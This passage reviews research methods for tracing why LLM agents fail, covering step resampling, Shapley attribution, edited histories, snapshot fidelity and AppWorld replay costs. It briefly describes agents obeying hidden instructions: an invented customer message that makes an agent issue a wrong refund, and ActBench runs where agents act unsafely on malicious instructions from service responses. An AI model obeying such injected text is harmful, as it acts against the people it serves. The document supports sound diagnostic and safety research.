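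### Resampling every step

Correcting a step requires someone to think of a better action. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) instead resamples the agent's own action at each step and compares the failure rate with the original outcome. Bogdan and colleagues similarly resampled sentences of reasoning.

Suppose a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. The table gives invented failure rates for an agent that follows the hidden instruction 40% of the time.

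| Step resampled | Runs that end in a wrong refund |
|---|---|
| 1. Looks up the order | 40% |
| 2. Decides to refund | 40% |
| 3. Issues the refund | 100% |
| 4. Writes the confirmation | 100% |

Resampling the harmless first step lowers the failure rate by 60 points, as much as resampling the decision itself, because the agent then makes every later choice again, including that decision. An early step can therefore show a large effect even when it had no influence on the outcome.

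Shah's solution is the point-of-commitment rule, which selects the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. In the example, this is step 2. After that step, having the agent decide again no longer makes the run succeed.

The step this rule selects can depend on the number of runs, because more runs can make an interval exclude zero. If the agent had a 3% chance of backing out at step 3, 20 samples would be too few to detect it, but 1,000 would be enough, and the rule would then select step 3. An analyst can avoid this by subtracting the failure rates for consecutive steps. The action at step 1 raised the chance of failure by 0 percentage points (40 − 40), and the action at step 2 raised it by 60 (100 − 40). This difference is what Du and colleagues call the advantage, applied to failure.

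### When two mistakes fail only together

Some failures require two mistakes, such as a wrong payment and a missed check. Shah tests the method on an invented process in which the outcome is bad only if two steps both go wrong. If each step independently goes wrong 30% of the time, the failure rate depends on which steps the analyst keeps from the failed run, as follows.

| Kept from the failed run | Failure rate |
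|---|---|
| Neither step | 9% |
| Only the first | 30% |
| Only the second | 30% |
| Both | 100% |

The two mistakes together raise the failure rate by 91 points, from 9% to 100%. Resampling from the first step lowers it by 91 points, because the agent makes both choices again, and resampling from the second lowers it by 70. These effects add up to 161 points, well over the 91-point increase. Subtracting consecutive failure rates (9%, 30% and 100%) gives the right total but assigns 21 points to the first step and 70 to the second, although the steps play identical roles.

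The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result, averages each step's contribution over the orders in which the steps could be added. Keeping the first step adds 21 points if the second has not been kept (30 − 9) and 70 points if it has (100 − 30), so the first step's share is the average, 45.5 points. The second step gets the same share, and the two shares add up to 91 points (100 − 9).

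Shah's program estimated 0.44 for the first step, 0.45 for the second and about zero for a third, irrelevant step. The unrounded estimates added up to 0.909, and the correct total was 0.91. In another invented process, which had a single decisive step, the point-of-commitment rule found that step.

These tests show that the calculations work when the assumptions hold. Shah's validation is entirely synthetic, so it doesn't show how accurate the method is on real agents. Shapley values may be especially hard to apply to real agents, because the analyst has to keep a later action while changing earlier ones. For example, if a changed step makes the agent look up a different order, the refund kept from the original run may make no sense. The number of combinations also doubles with each added step and exceeds a million for a run of 20 steps, so Shah's program estimates the values from a random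 sample of step orderings.

### Changing what the agent sees of its past

Developers often blame an agent's failure on something in its history rather than on one action. They may say, for example, that its earlier errors piled up and confused it. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that such a claim needs an experiment in which researchers restore the agent's environment to a point in the run, change only the history it sees, and let it continue. The paper names four kinds of change to the history.

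- A healed history corrects the earlier errors.
- A provenance swap keeps the text identical but attributes it to someone else, such as a tool instead of the agent itself.
- A placebo history has the same length but harmless content, which tests whether length alone is the problem.
- A counterfactual injection adds an error where there was none.

Researchers have used each kind before. In one study that Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe, models openly corrected a wrong claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it appeared to come from a user or a tool than when it appeared in their own thoughts.

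Editing an agent's history without changing its environment measures only the effect of what the agent sees. If the agent deleted a file by mistake and researchers edit the deletion out of the history, the history will describe a file that no longer exists. To measure the full effect of the mistake, researchers have to restart the run from before the deletion, or restore the file as well as editing the history.

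Pakhomov and Nijkamp also give an example of how logs can mislead without an experiment. They analyzed logs from ActBench, a safety test in which agents encounter malicious instructions, to see how the instructions reached the agents that then acted unsafely. In 84.9% of 9,199 unsafe runs, the instructions came in responses from online services. That figure mostly reflects the benchmark's design, because 84.6% of the labeled tasks used service responses. It does not show that agents are especially vulnerable to them. After adjustment for the type of attack and the unsafe behavior, the odds ratio was 1.15 (0.63 to 2.02), which is compatible with no difference or with a considerable one in either direction.

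### Identical snapshots that continue differently

This kind of experiment depends on restoring the run correctly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this in a simulated environment whose tools sometimes fail at random. They saved 24 states partway through runs, restored them, and continued the runs with a fixed script instead of a language model so that the agent's decisions could not vary.

The restored files were byte-for-byte identical to the saved ones, but the continuation still differed from the live run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The environment took its random failures from a sequence of numbers, and the snapshot had not recorded the run's position in that sequence. When the researchers saved and restored that position too, the continuations from all 24 states matched the live run.

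Two common checks would have missed the problem. Five copies of each snapshot matched in all 24 states because they all started from the same wrong position. The final grade was also the same every time because the script kept retrying until its tools worked.

Estimating the average effect of an edit only requires the random failures to follow the same probabilities in the edited and unedited runs. A claim about one particular run requires an exact match, which may be impossible with a model on a company's servers. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests to one such model with the same random seed, none of four comparable pairs of responses matched.

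### Replaying 71 failures in AppWorld

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, examined the same problem in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps for messages, music and payments. They re-ran the recorded code from all 71 failed runs in an old collection, without a model. One version used the original settings as far as they knew them, and the other reset the random number generator before every step. They ran each version twice and counted a run as reproduced only if both attempts matched the record.

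| What had to match | Original settings | Generator reset at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and test results | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
| Database changes and test results | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| Test results only | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

The gap of 26 runs shrinks to four when printed output doesn't count. With the original settings, 25 runs first differed from the record in text about when a login credential expired, which usually didn't affect the final database. But a live agent would have read that text and might have reacted to it.

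Two replays could pass all three checks and still behave differently afterward. In two replays of one run, the output, the databases and the test results all matched, but one replay had created 20 different login credentials and the other had created the same one repeatedly. Liu and Lu then ran a short program that logged out with the latest credential and tried to add a playlist with the first. It succeeded in the first replay and failed in the second. When they made the two credentials identical in both replays, the program failed in both. The result of testing a correction in only one of these replays could therefore depend on hidden login data.

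The study covers one old version of one environment and does not test any corrections to the agents' work. It shows that hidden differences can affect later steps, but not how often they would change a diagnosis.

### What a causal replay needs and what it costs

A replay is good evidence that a step contributed to a failure if it meets four conditions.

- The restored run matches the original in everything that later steps depend on. Researchers should check this against the live run, or against a run that they rebuild by repeating the recorded steps, because copies of one snapshot can share the same error.
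- An unedited control starts from the same step and gets as many continuations as the edited run.
- The edit takes effect and changes only what the claim is about.
- The difference is too large for chance to explain. If researchers try many steps and pick the one with the largest effect, they need new continuations to estimate that effect, since the largest of many noisy estimates is usually too high.

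Few studies meet all four. Ma and colleagues did not subtract the success rate of unedited reruns. Canale and Soulis did, and they also verified that repeating the recorded actions reproduced every observation, which they had designed their environment to allow. Pakhomov and Nijkamp report that no measured rate of agreement between restored and original runs had been published for any of the earlier methods they reviewed.

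Canale and Soulis used ten continuations to test a single diagnosis, which is enough to detect only very large effects in one run. Five successes out of five against one out of five would just reach the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 30% one takes about 40 continuations of each kind.

Searching every step takes far more computation. The failed runs in their benchmark average 66 steps. Resampling each step 100 times and continuing to the end would take about 221,000 steps, as many as 3,350 complete runs. Canale and Soulis used small models as the agents and estimate that a frontier model would need 10 to 100 times as much computing power per test. A judge can instead read the log and suggest a few likely steps to replay. This takes much less computation, but the true cause may not be among those steps.

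The software also has to support replay. The published Who&When logs lacked the information needed to restart a run, so Ma and colleagues collected new failures and added a way to save and restore each step. Outside services may respond differently during a replay. In one of Luan and colleagues' replays, Wikipedia rejected a request it had answered in the original run. Shah's method does not cover tools with real side effects, such as sending an email or paying a refund. To replay those steps, developers first have to build simulated versions of the tools.
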